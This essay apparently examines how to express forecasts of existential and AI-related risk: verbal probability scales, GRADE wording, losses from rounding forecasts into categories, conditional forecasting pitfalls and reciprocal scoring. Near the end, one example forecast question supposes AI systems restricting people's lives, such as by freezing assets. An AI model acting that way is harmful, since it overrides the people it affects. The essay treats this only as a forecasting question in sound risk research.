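A list for existential risk could use steps that shrink with the probability, so that each range starts at a tenth of the value where it ends. Here is one possible version, with invented labels:

| Term | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| High | 10% or more |
| Moderate | 1% to 10% |
| Low | 0.1% to 1% |
| Very low | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Extremely low | Below 0.01% |

The experts' 3% is now "moderate" and the superforecasters' 0.38% is "low", so readers can see that the two groups disagree. They can also see the effect of a policy that cuts the risk from 3% to 0.3%.

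Most plausible policies would do less than that, and the term on the list would usually stay the same. Halving a risk moves it by $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$ of a step. If the baseline is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step on a logarithmic scale, halving the risk changes the term about 30% of the time. It changes neither term in our example, since 1.5% is still "moderate" and 0.19% is still "low". The licensing rule that cuts the risk from 4% to 3% moves it by $\log_{10}(4/3) \approx 0.12$ of a step, so a cut of that relative size would change the term about one time in eight.

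If each term covered a factor of two, halving a probability would always change its term. But covering the range from 100% down to 0.01% would then take 14 terms instead of four. People might as well use percentages as learn 14 terms, and Budescu and colleagues' volunteers had trouble keeping five phrases in order.

The number of steps also doesn't show how much risk a policy removes. Moving from "high" to "moderate" could mean a fall from 30% to 3%, or 27 percentage points, while moving from "very low" to "extremely low" removes less than 0.1 percentage points. A list like this can roughly describe the baseline risk, but describing a policy's effect requires separate terms.

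### Separate words for size and certainty

Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for describing effects. Many reviewers of medical evidence use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the certainty of evidence about each effect of a treatment. GRADE's standard sentences use one set of words for the size of an effect and another for the certainty of the evidence.

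| Certainty of the evidence | Large reduction | Small but important reduction | Trivial effect or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | "results in a large reduction" | "reduces slightly" | "results in little to no difference" |
| Moderate | "probably results in a large reduction" | "probably reduces slightly" | "probably results in little to no difference" |
| Low | "may result in a large reduction" | "may reduce slightly" | "may result in little to no difference" |
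| Very low | "the evidence is very uncertain" | "the evidence is very uncertain" | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

For an effect of moderate size, reviewers write simply that the treatment "reduces" the outcome. They start by rating evidence from randomised trials as high certainty, then lower the rating if the trials have serious flaws, contradict one another, give imprecise results or studied rather different patients. They also lower it if they suspect that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished.

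Separate words for certainty would stop forecasters from using "little or no change" both when they think a policy has no effect and when they don't know its effect. Under GRADE, a reviewer with good evidence that a drug doesn't work writes that it "results in little to no difference", while a reviewer with hardly any evidence writes that the evidence is very uncertain and doesn't state the size of the effect.

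In GRADE, "probably" means that the evidence is of moderate certainty, with no percentage attached, so readers outside medicine could misunderstand it. A US intelligence analyst, for example, would take it to mean a 55–80% chance. ODNI tries to prevent this kind of confusion by forbidding analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University notes that unexplained confidence language appeared in the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the war.

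GRADE's words for size depend on thresholds that reviewers set for each outcome, often as a number of people per thousand. To use invented figures, ten fewer deaths per thousand patients might count as a large effect, and ten fewer mild headaches as a trivial one. "Large" therefore includes a judgment about how much the effect matters. This is a reason to keep words for effects even if Mandel and Irwin are right about probability words. A range can replace "likely" with little loss, but a minister who reads "a fall of 0.5 points" can't tell whether experts consider that a lot.

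A GRADE sentence about a drug might be "Compared with placebo, the drug probably results in a large reduction in hip fractures within three years." The equivalent for the licensing rule would be:

> Compared with a voluntary code, the licensing rule probably results in a large reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100.

The sentence specifies the alternative and the end date, but readers can't interpret "large" until someone sets thresholds. They could look like this:

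| Wording | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Large reduction | More than 0.5 percentage points |
| Reduction | 0.05 to 0.5 points |
| Slight reduction | 0.005 to 0.05 points |
| Little to no difference | Less than 0.005 points in either direction |

Increases would need matching thresholds. On this scale, the licensing rule's cut from 4% to 3% is a "large reduction". Halving the experts' 3% estimate would also be a "large reduction", but halving the superforecasters' 0.38% would be only a "reduction". Thresholds based on a share of the baseline would give both halvings the same label.

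The lowest threshold is the hardest to set. About eight billion people are alive today, so 0.005 percentage points of extinction risk amounts to 400,000 expected deaths. No medical reviewer would call that "little to no difference". But lowering the threshold would require forecasters to distinguish effects far smaller than they can plausibly estimate.

"Probably" needs a new rule too. There are no randomised trials of policies against existential risk, and the other evidence is indirect, so a reviewer who followed GRADE strictly would rate the certainty as very low for almost every policy. The reviewer would then write the same sentence about almost all of them, that the evidence is very uncertain. This may well be a fair description, but it would not help a minister choose between policies.

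Forecasters could instead choose the word based on their own probabilities. They might write "probably" when they see at least a 70% chance that the effect is as large as stated, and "may" when they see a 40–70% chance. They would also have to give the chance that the policy raises the risk, because "probably" doesn't convey it.

Some forecasters will be confident that a policy helps but unable to choose between "slight" and "large". Under a rule from Mastrandrea and colleagues, climate scientists who know the direction of a change but not its size should report their confidence in the direction and explain how far they can rule out a change the other way. Those who know the order of magnitude should give it, and those who can support a range or a full probability distribution should give one. A panel on AI policy could adopt the same rule so that forecasters don't have to guess a size.

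The panel should also print the threshold beside the label each time, as in "a large reduction (more than 0.5 percentage points)". The evidence that readers ignore separate lists comes from experiments on probability words, but readers probably won't look up "large reduction" any more often than "very unlikely".

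## How much accuracy is lost when numbers become categories

Even when readers know what range a label covers, the label gives them less information than the forecaster's number. Friedman and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy by replacing each forecast in a large numeric set with the midpoint of its category and comparing the scores before and after.

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The study covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a candidate would win Russia's 2012 presidential election. The superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year.

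### One forecast on four scales

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that North Korea will detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Under Directive 203, this is "very unlikely", a category that covers 5–20%, so the forecast is rounded to the midpoint, 12.5%. Friedman and colleagues also tried rounding to seven equal categories, as in another US intelligence list. They used three equal categories to represent low, moderate and high confidence, and two to represent phrases such as "we judge", which suggest only that a statement is probably true.

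| Scale | The 10% becomes | Brier score if no test | Brier score if test | Average if 1 in 10 such events happens | Rounding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 10% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.0900 | – |
| Directive 203 | 12.5% | 0.016 | 0.766 | 0.0906 | 0.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 7.1% | 0.005 | 0.862 | 0.0908 | 0.9% |
| Three equal categories | 16.7% | 0.028 | 0.694 | 0.0944 | 4.9% |
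| Two equal categories | 25% | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.1125 | 25% |

Rounding can improve the score of a single forecast. If North Korea does test a bomb, 25% was a better forecast than 10%. The loss appears only over many forecasts. If events with a forecast probability of $p$ happen with frequency $p$, and the category's midpoint is $m$, the expected Brier score after rounding is

$$p(1-p) + (m-p)^2$$

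If an event's true probability is $p$, forecasting $p$ gives an expected squared error (Brier score) of $p(1-p)$, and rounding the forecast to $m$ adds $(m-p)^2$. Because the distance is squared, rounding 10% to 25% adds 36 times as much error as rounding it to 12.5%.

### The results

Friedman and colleagues calculated each group's average Brier score on every question before and after rounding, and then the percentage change. The table gives the mean change, with the median in brackets.

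| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score before rounding | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Directive 203 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three equal categories | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
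| Two equal categories | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives 10.4% instead of 40.4% for superforecasters with seven equal categories. This is probably a misprint, because the slides *Returns to Precision* also give 40.4%.

Better forecasters lost more accuracy on every scale because they can better distinguish between events that the categories group together. For example, replacing 10% and 20% with "very unlikely" reduces a forecaster's accuracy only if their 20% forecasts come true more often than their 10% forecasts.

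The boundaries of the categories also matter. Superforecasters lost 6.1% on Directive 203 and 40.4% on the equal scale, though both have seven categories. Directive 203 has narrow categories at the ends of the scale, where superforecasters are most accurate. Its categories for "likely" and "unlikely" are wider as a result, which made most forecasts slightly worse.

The result for three categories depends on treating "high confidence" as a probability of 67–100%. Friedman and colleagues do this because analysts often seem to use confidence and probability interchangeably, although in principle confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, not how probable the judgment is.

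### Why the percentages are so large

The superforecasters' rounding loss of 562% is an average of percentage changes on separate questions, which can be very large when the original score is close to zero. It does not mean that their average score rose by 562%, from 0.093 to about 0.62, because the worst possible score with two categories is $0.75^2 = 0.5625$.

The mean percentage change in score makes rounding look worse than it is, because a score can improve by at most 100% but can worsen by any amount. Suppose every superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. Their score is $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. Rounding to two categories changes the forecast to 25% and the score to 0.0625, which is more than 15,000% worse. One question like this among 380 adds about 41 percentage points to the mean. If the event does happen, rounding improves the score from 0.96 to 0.56, a change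 of only 41%.

The medians limit the influence of extreme questions, but even they probably overstate the change in superforecasters' average score. With two categories, every forecast on the right side of 50% scores 0.0625 and every forecast on the wrong side scores 0.5625. Mellers and colleagues report that the project's combined forecasts were on the right side 86% of the time. If the same was true of superforecasters' individual forecasts, their average score after rounding would be:

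$$0.86 \times 0.0625 + 0.14 \times 0.5625 \approx 0.13$$

That is about 42% worse than 0.093. The estimate is rough, but a 42% loss is still serious, and 42% is a more useful figure than 562% for anyone who relies on many forecasts.

### Forecasts near zero

Almost all estimates of existential risk would fall in the lowest of seven equal categories, which runs from 0% to about 14%. Friedman and colleagues report rounding losses for this category separately, using both the Brier score and a logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. In the table, a minus sign means rounding improved the score.

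| Group | Brier score: mean | Brier score: median | Logarithmic score: mean | Logarithmic score: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 3.4% | −0.5% | −1.1% | −7.5% |
| Superforecasters | 85.8% | 32.2% | 70.4% | 55.0% |

Superforecasters lost far more accuracy here than in the middle category, where their mean loss was 1.8%. Their mean loss of 70.4% on the logarithmic score was not statistically significant, but their median loss was. For forecasters as a whole, rounding improved the median Brier score slightly and the logarithmic score more.

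The most likely explanation is overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster says "1%" and rounding to a category changes this to 7.1%. The change improves the forecaster's average Brier score if such events happen more than about 4.1% of the time, and their average logarithmic score if the events happen more than about 3.2% of the time. If the events happen 3.5% of the time, rounding therefore improves the logarithmic score but worsens the Brier score.

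Rounding might also improve some of the most extreme forecasts by the overconfident officials in Friedman's later study. But it is a crude remedy for overconfidence because it makes some forecasts more extreme, such as when it moves 13% down to 7.1%. Training forecasters, or adjusting their numbers based on their past errors, would address the problem more directly.

For existential risk, the midpoint itself is a problem. Rounding the 2022 superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI to the midpoint of the lowest category multiplies it by about 19:

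$$\frac{7.14\%}{0.38\%} \approx 19$$

The AI experts' 3% also becomes 7.1%, so the disagreement between the groups disappears, and so does the effect of a policy that halves either estimate.

One objection is that nobody would take the lowest category to mean its midpoint, 7.1%, when the subject is extinction. Friedman and colleagues also replaced each category's midpoint with the average of the actual forecasts in that category, and report that their findings held. For existential risk, such an average would be much lower than 7.1%, but the reader would need to know it, and it would still hide both the disagreement and the effect of the policy.

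### Why people on both sides can cite the study

Forecasters as a whole lost less than 1% of their accuracy when their numbers were converted to Directive 203's seven terms. Ordinary forecasters lost little even with seven equal categories, and at the ends of the scale the typical loss was zero or slightly negative. If experts on existential risk are like ordinary forecasters, precise numbers may add little accuracy over words.

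Someone who prefers numbers can reply that rounding to Directive 203's terms made every group's forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. An organisation that makes everyone use the same few categories therefore loses the most information from its best forecasters.

Both descriptions are accurate. The disagreement is partly about whether forecasters of existential risk are more like superforecasters or ordinary volunteers, and nobody can check this by scoring their forecasts of existential catastrophe. Some of them are superforecasters, but they showed their skill on questions that resolve within months, and it may not extend to a question about 2100.

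A small rounding loss is also less reassuring for policy effects than it sounds. Suppose the licensing rule really does lower the risk from 4% to 3%, and a forecaster ignores the rule and keeps saying 4%. Their expected Brier score is

$$0.03 \times 0.97 + (0.04 - 0.03)^2 = 0.0292$$

instead of 0.0291, which is only 0.34% worse. A forecaster could miss the whole effect of the policy and lose about half as much, in percentage terms, as the average forecaster lost from Directive 203's words. The Brier score squares errors, so it hardly registers a difference of one percentage point, although a minister may care a great deal about a one-point change in the risk of extinction. A scale can therefore do well on this test and still be useless for comparing policies.

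### How many categories forecasters can use

For each of 375 questions, Friedman and colleagues also rounded the forecasts into more and more equal categories until the median loss of accuracy was no longer statistically greater than zero. This took 6.1 categories on average, and 42% of questions needed more than seven.

They then did the same for each person and found that the average superforecaster could reliably use 11.3 categories. The study's simplest regression implies that an ordinary forecaster of average age and accuracy could reliably use between three and four, fewer than the five steps on the scale from "substantial reduction" to "substantial increase".

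People make many more distinctions than three or four categories allow when they are free to choose. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters used an average of 22 different probabilities in the tournament's second year and 30 in each of the next two. Much of this extra detail may be noise, but the test can't show that all of it is, because a small loss of accuracy is hard to detect in one person's forecasts. People who answered more questions had higher thresholds, partly because more data make small losses easier to find. Three or four is therefore better understood as the number of categories for which there is clear evidence.

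Training and teamwork seem to help people use more categories. People whom the project randomly assigned to an hour of training in probability could use about 0.65 more categories than others of similar accuracy. Working in a team added about half a category.

Education, numeracy and thinking style made no significant difference to how much accuracy forecasters lost when their numbers became categories, and Friedman and colleagues conclude that precision doesn't require special quantitative skills. But their analysis compared people with equal Brier scores, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. Mellers and colleagues report that better forecasters tended to score higher on tests of numeracy and intelligence. If numeracy makes people more accurate, and accuracy allows finer distinctions, comparing only people of equal accuracy would hide most of numeracy's effect.

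### Adding noise instead of rounding

A forecaster who writes "24.566%" probably doesn't know the last three digits. In the forum post *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, niplav (2023) looks for the point at which extra digits stop adding information and argues that rounding is a bad way to find it.

One objection is that rounding can improve scores by luck. If it moves a forecast from 75% to 77% and the event happens, the score improves, so scores for small sets of forecasts can rise and fall as the rounding gets coarser. Another is that very coarse rounding moves every forecast to 50%, which improves the score of anyone who does worse than chance. Categories of equal width also treat 96% and 99.99999% as close together, although the first implies one failure in 25 cases and the second one in ten million.

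niplav's alternative is to add random noise to the log-odds of each forecast. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that figure. Shifting the log-odds by a fixed amount multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the method treats a change from 0.1% to 0.2% as about as large as one from 1% to 2%. After adding noise, niplav converts the log-odds back to probabilities, calculates the logarithmic score, and repeats this many times. The precision of the set is the amount of noise at which the average score becomes noticeably worse.

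With a threshold of 0.01 for "noticeably", niplav got noise levels of 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's survey forecasts, 1.32 for the website PredictionBook and 1.19 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. Lower figures mean finer precision. The post gives the unit as bits, but its worked example uses natural logarithms. If the figures use natural logarithms, noise of 1.50 multiplies or divides the odds by up to 2.1, so a forecast of 3% could become anything from 1.4% to 6.1%.

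If a policy halved a 3% risk, the change would be within that noise, but forecasters may still be able to tell 3% from 1.5%. The noise worsens a well-calibrated forecaster's expected score roughly nine times as much at 50% as at 3%, so the results mostly reflect forecasts in the middle of the scale. The threshold of 0.01 is also arbitrary, as niplav acknowledges.

One commenter on the post doubted that precision is a single quantity, because it depends on the scoring rule. The commenter also pointed out that noise can improve bad forecasts if they are scored with the Brier score instead of the logarithmic one. Suppose someone gives 1% to an event that happens, and noise turns the forecast into 0.4% half the time and 2.7% the other half. The average Brier score improves from 0.980 to 0.970.

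Another commenter imagined two people who both give a 32.69230769% chance of drawing a red marble from an urn. Alice watched someone put in 17 red marbles out of 52, and Bob made the number up. Any measure based on forecasts and outcomes would score them equally, whatever colour comes out. Alice's forecasts would prove more accurate over many urns, but with only one urn, the only way to tell them apart is to ask how they got their numbers. The same is true of a forecast of human extinction.

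### From tournament questions to policies

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project gave only numeric probabilities. Friedman and colleagues calculated how accurate the forecasts would have been if people had formed a numeric judgment and then reported its category. They defend this method by arguing that an analyst has to place a judgment on the probability scale before choosing a term from an official list.

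People may think differently when they answer in words. *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty* (2013) describes an experiment in which one group made predictions in words and another in numbers. After the researchers converted the words to numbers using a separate calibration, the verbal group's predictions were more accurate. The researchers suggest that this group drew on broader knowledge. If this holds more widely, an expert might do best to reason in words and then convert the conclusion to a number. But readers can't recover that accuracy from the words alone, because they don't have the researchers' calibration.

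Friedman and colleagues' method also favors verbal categories, because it assumes that readers recover the exact midpoint of each one. The experiments with climate and intelligence reports found that readers often don't. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* compared the probabilities implied by intelligence reports with those from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth by 11.4 percentage points on average. Vague wording may explain some of that gap, but a market also combines many people's opinions, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

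The tournament forecasts were also short-term, made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Results were similar for shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but the horizon for a 2100 forecast is more than 350 times that average.

Friedman and colleagues argue that if precision is useful in foreign policy, where prediction is unusually hard, it should also be useful in medicine, law and climate science. That argument doesn't extend to existential risk, which is even harder to forecast because forecasters get no feedback on it.

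The biggest difference is that forecasters in the tournament estimated whether events would happen, not how much a policy would change their probability. Rounding two probabilities and then subtracting them can badly distort a policy's effect. With seven equal categories, a fall from 13% to 1% disappears, because both figures round to 7.1%. A fall from 14.5% to 14% crosses a category boundary, so half a point becomes about 14 points (21.4% to 7.1%). Forecasters who choose a category for the change itself avoid this error, but the tournament results can't show how much accuracy they would lose by doing so.

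## Forecasting policy effects in numbers

Researchers can avoid rounding by asking forecasters for two numbers, the probability of a bad outcome with a policy and the probability without it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk that large language models will help someone cause a deadly epidemic.

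### An epidemic in 2028

Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Participants then estimated the same risk in thirteen scenarios in which language models had become more capable. If a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting lab experiments, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Some of the other scenarios raised it by about as much, and superforecasters gave similar answers.

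To estimate the effect of safeguards, participants assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% if two requirements were both in place. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen their customers and orders.

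The safeguards therefore lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. The assumed capability had added 0.95 points to the baseline of 0.3%, so the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

Even with numeric forecasts, readers can easily compare the wrong figures. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 1.5% and then the 0.4%, but the two figures come from different scenarios, so subtracting one from the other overstates the effect of the safeguards.

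The outcome is also far less severe than extinction, since 100,000 deaths is about one person in 80,000. The 0.3% risk is for a single year and would add up to about 20% by 2100 if it stayed constant, so it isn't comparable with the 3% and 0.38% estimates for extinction from AI. The 68% cut may not apply to extinction risk, because a group able to build a pathogen that could kill everyone might also be able to evade screening.

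A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. The institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader outcome, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

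That 0.3% is surprising because one of the conditions in the original study had been met by then. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Based on what the original experts said they would believe in that case, the later median should have been nearer 1.5%. The two surveys may have included different people, and some of the later group may not have known about o3's result or may have thought the test unimportant. But people may also be poor at predicting how an event would change their forecasts.

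### What "marginally" and "substantially" described

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, which had recently called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. About 20 forecasters and subject experts took part, with five or six answering each question on average. Most questions asked how likely a policy would be if some event happened, or how likely a dangerous development would be if a policy were in force. One such development was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable.

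The workshop report says that limits on computing power would "marginally increase" the number of leading AI labs. A footnote gives the underlying probabilities of more than ten organisations being at the forefront in 2030 as 51% and 68%. The table compares this change with others that the two projects described in words.

| Description | Change in probability | Absolute change | Relative change | Change in odds |
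|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power "marginally increase" the number of labs | 51% to 68% | +17 points | +33% | × 2.0 |
| AI capabilities "increase substantially" the risk of an epidemic | 0.3% to 1.5% | +1.2 points | +400% | × 5.1 |
| Safeguards "substantially reduce" that risk | 1.25% to 0.4% | −0.85 points | −68% | ÷ 3.2 |
| Restricting how AI models call other models is "potentially a high impact intervention" against self-improvement | 90% to 67% | −23 points | −26% | ÷ 4.4 |

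In percentage points, the "marginal" increase is 14 times as large as the "substantial" one. Relative change might explain the choice of words for the labs and the epidemic, but not why the same workshop report describes a rise of a third as marginal and a cut of a quarter as potentially high impact. The words fit the changes in odds best, since the "marginal" change is the smallest on that measure. This may be a coincidence, as there are only four examples, and few readers would think to convert the words into odds.

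Metaculus's use of "marginally" can reasonably be defended, because it describes the number of labs, while the footnote gives the probability that there will be more than ten. If forecasters expected about ten labs either way, one or two more could raise that probability a good deal, even though the number itself would change only slightly. Readers can consider this explanation only because the footnote gives the figures.

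### Why conditional forecasts can mislead

The workshop's figures are conditional forecasts, so the difference between two of them isn't necessarily the policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. A government is more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still predict more deaths in a year with a mandate than in one without.

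AI policy could have the same problem. Participants in the Metaculus workshop gave a 30% chance that the US would limit computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. Suppose these figures also apply to the licensing rule, and that the chance of a serious accident is 50%. An accident would be a sign that AI systems are hard to control, so the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 is higher in a world that has one. The rule cuts the risk by a quarter whether or not there is an accident. (Apart from the 30% and 10%, the figures are invented.)

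| | Accident | No accident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adopting the rule | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Risk without the rule | 7.2% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Risk with the rule | 5.4% | 0.6% | 3% |

The rule lowers the average risk from 4% to 3%. But now imagine 100 worlds that fit the table. The rule is in force in 20 of them, and 15 of those 20 had an accident. Of the 80 worlds without the rule, only 35 had one. The conditional risks are:

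$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{rule}) = \tfrac{15}{20} \times 5.4\% + \tfrac{5}{20} \times 0.6\% = 4.2\%$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no rule}) = \tfrac{35}{80} \times 7.2\% + \tfrac{45}{80} \times 0.8\% = 3.6\%$$

Someone who subtracted these forecasts would conclude that the rule raises the risk by 0.6 points. A forecaster answering in words could make the same mistake and call the rule a "mild increase", so using change categories doesn't prevent it.

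Karger and colleagues solve this by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else the same at first. Forecasters then don't have to think about what might have led to the policy. If the policy started in a year instead, they would also have to predict what the world will be like by then.

The baseline question needs care too. Karger and colleagues suggest comparing the forecast under immediate adoption with an ordinary forecast that makes no assumption about the policy. But an ordinary forecast includes the chance that the government adopts the policy anyway. In the example it would be 3.72%, and the rule would seem to lower the risk by 0.72 points instead of one. They mention this problem in a footnote and suggest adding a question that assumes the government does not adopt the policy immediately. For the licensing rule, the questions could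 be:

> If the government adopted the licensing rule tomorrow, for reasons unrelated to new evidence about AI, what would be the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100? What would that probability be if the government never adopted the rule?

The instructions should tell forecasters to include the rule's consequences, such as companies moving abroad, because forecasters could otherwise read "everything else the same" as excluding them. A minister deciding whether to act now or wait would also need a version of the baseline question in which the government could adopt the rule later.

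Policies that tend to come together cause a similar problem. The workshop gave a 67% chance of self-improvement if the US restricted how AI models call other models, and a 60% chance if it also controlled the export of powerful models. The chance of the restrictions by 2027 was 7%, and the chance of both policies was 5%. So in five out of seven worlds with the restrictions, the export controls are in force too. If $x$ is the chance of self-improvement with the restrictions alone, then

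$$7 \times 67\% = 5 \times 60\% + 2x$$

and $x$ is about 85%. On these figures, the restrictions alone would lower the chance of self-improvement from 90% to 85%, not to 67%. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures are medians from a handful of people, whose answers may not fit together. But an official who took the 23-point difference as the effect of the restrictions could be badly wrong.

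The safeguards question in the biorisk study avoids some of this problem, because participants compared worlds in which AI had given non-experts the same ability to make influenza. But those worlds could still differ in other ways. For instance, a country might require DNA screening only after a bioterrorist attack, and experts who imagined that may have underestimated how much the safeguards help.

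### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasters need an incentive to work hard on estimates that nobody can score, and better wording doesn't provide one. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group.

Suppose three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they get a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable, since anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does careful work, the other two have to do it too to match.

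Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. A forecaster gives a forecast $f$ of an unknown quantity $\theta$, and the average of everyone's forecasts is $\bar f$. The forecaster's payoff is

$$U = -\alpha (f - \theta)^2 - \pi (f - \bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

where $\alpha$ is how much they care about being right, $\pi$ is the size of the prize and $C(e)$ is the cost of their effort. Their best forecast is a weighted average of their own estimate of $\theta$ and what they expect others to say. If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's best guess about the others is the same as their best guess about the truth, so they do best by being honest. A larger prize also makes more research worthwhile.

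The argument depends heavily on unbiased information. If everyone relies on the same misleading study, they will agree on a wrong answer and still win the prize.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked, such as the price of oil or the number of Covid-19 cases in New York about two weeks later. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. Prizes went to the people closest to the real outcomes in the first group, to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters in the second, and to people picked at random in the third. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Predicting the superforecasters worked about as well as predicting reality, and clearly better than having no incentive to be accurate. It did slightly worse than predicting reality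 on a measure that covered people's full range of forecasts (−0.51 against −0.61).

In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records predicted US deaths from Covid-19 under reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster earned more by being closer to the other team's median. They predicted deaths with no sudden change in policy, and then with each of 11 policies and two combinations. The teams had no contact with each other.

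The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. The option they expected to be most effective combined a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. They expected it to save fewer lives than the total for its three parts, presumably because masks do less good when people stay at home. The numeric forecasts show this overlap, which would be hidden if each part were rated a "mild reduction" and the combination a "substantial reduction".

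The results also show a problem with subtracting medians:

| Policy | Median forecast of deaths in 2020 | Reduction from the median baseline of 285,000 | Median of forecasters' expected reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination with masks and stay-at-home order | 236,188 | 48,812 | 48,000 |
| Stay-at-home order | 250,000 | 35,000 | 27,500 |
| Mask mandate | 255,000 | 30,000 | 20,750 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 270,000 | 15,000 | 0 |

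Subtracting one median from the other suggests that the vaccine prize would save 15,000 lives in 2020, but the typical forecaster expected it to save none. Researchers should therefore calculate each person's expected effect before taking the median. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in the biorisk study may also differ from the effect the typical forecaster expected, since both figures are medians.

Agreement between the teams doesn't show that they were right. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September, the US had already reported almost 317,000. The forecasters could still have been right about which policies were best, and later research supports parts of their ranking, such as the finding that bans on large gatherings were among the less effective measures. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home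 orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than many real orders.

Some forecasters also tailored their answers to the scoring rule. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 said they had sometimes given forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. The most common reason was that they thought their own team's median, even if inaccurate, was a good guide to the other team's.

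For existential risk, the choice of panel matters more than any of this. A forecaster paid to match the 2022 superforecasters should have said 0.38% for extinction from AI, and one paid to match the AI experts should have said 3%. The method can reward careful work on either answer, but it can't settle which panel forecasters should match. It also penalises anyone with a good argument that the panel hasn't heard. Large teams that share information reduce this problem, but not if the panel hears the argument and wrongly rejects it.

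Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend the method for long-range forecasts and for comparing ways to reduce existential risk. They argue that even modest improvements that only help with planning one to five years ahead could save a very large number of lives.

Researchers could also use reciprocal scoring with change categories by paying people to predict the other group's median category. The incentive would probably be weaker, because a five-step scale would produce many ties, and people could often match the other group by choosing "little or no change" without much thought.

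### Linking events by 2030 to extinction by 2100

Tying long-run forecasts to earlier events also makes them easier to check. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named events that would change that probability. The events each had to have at least a 10% chance of happening.

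The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. One is whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. A conditional tree starts with a question like this, branches according to the answer, and ends each branch with an estimate of the risk of extinction.

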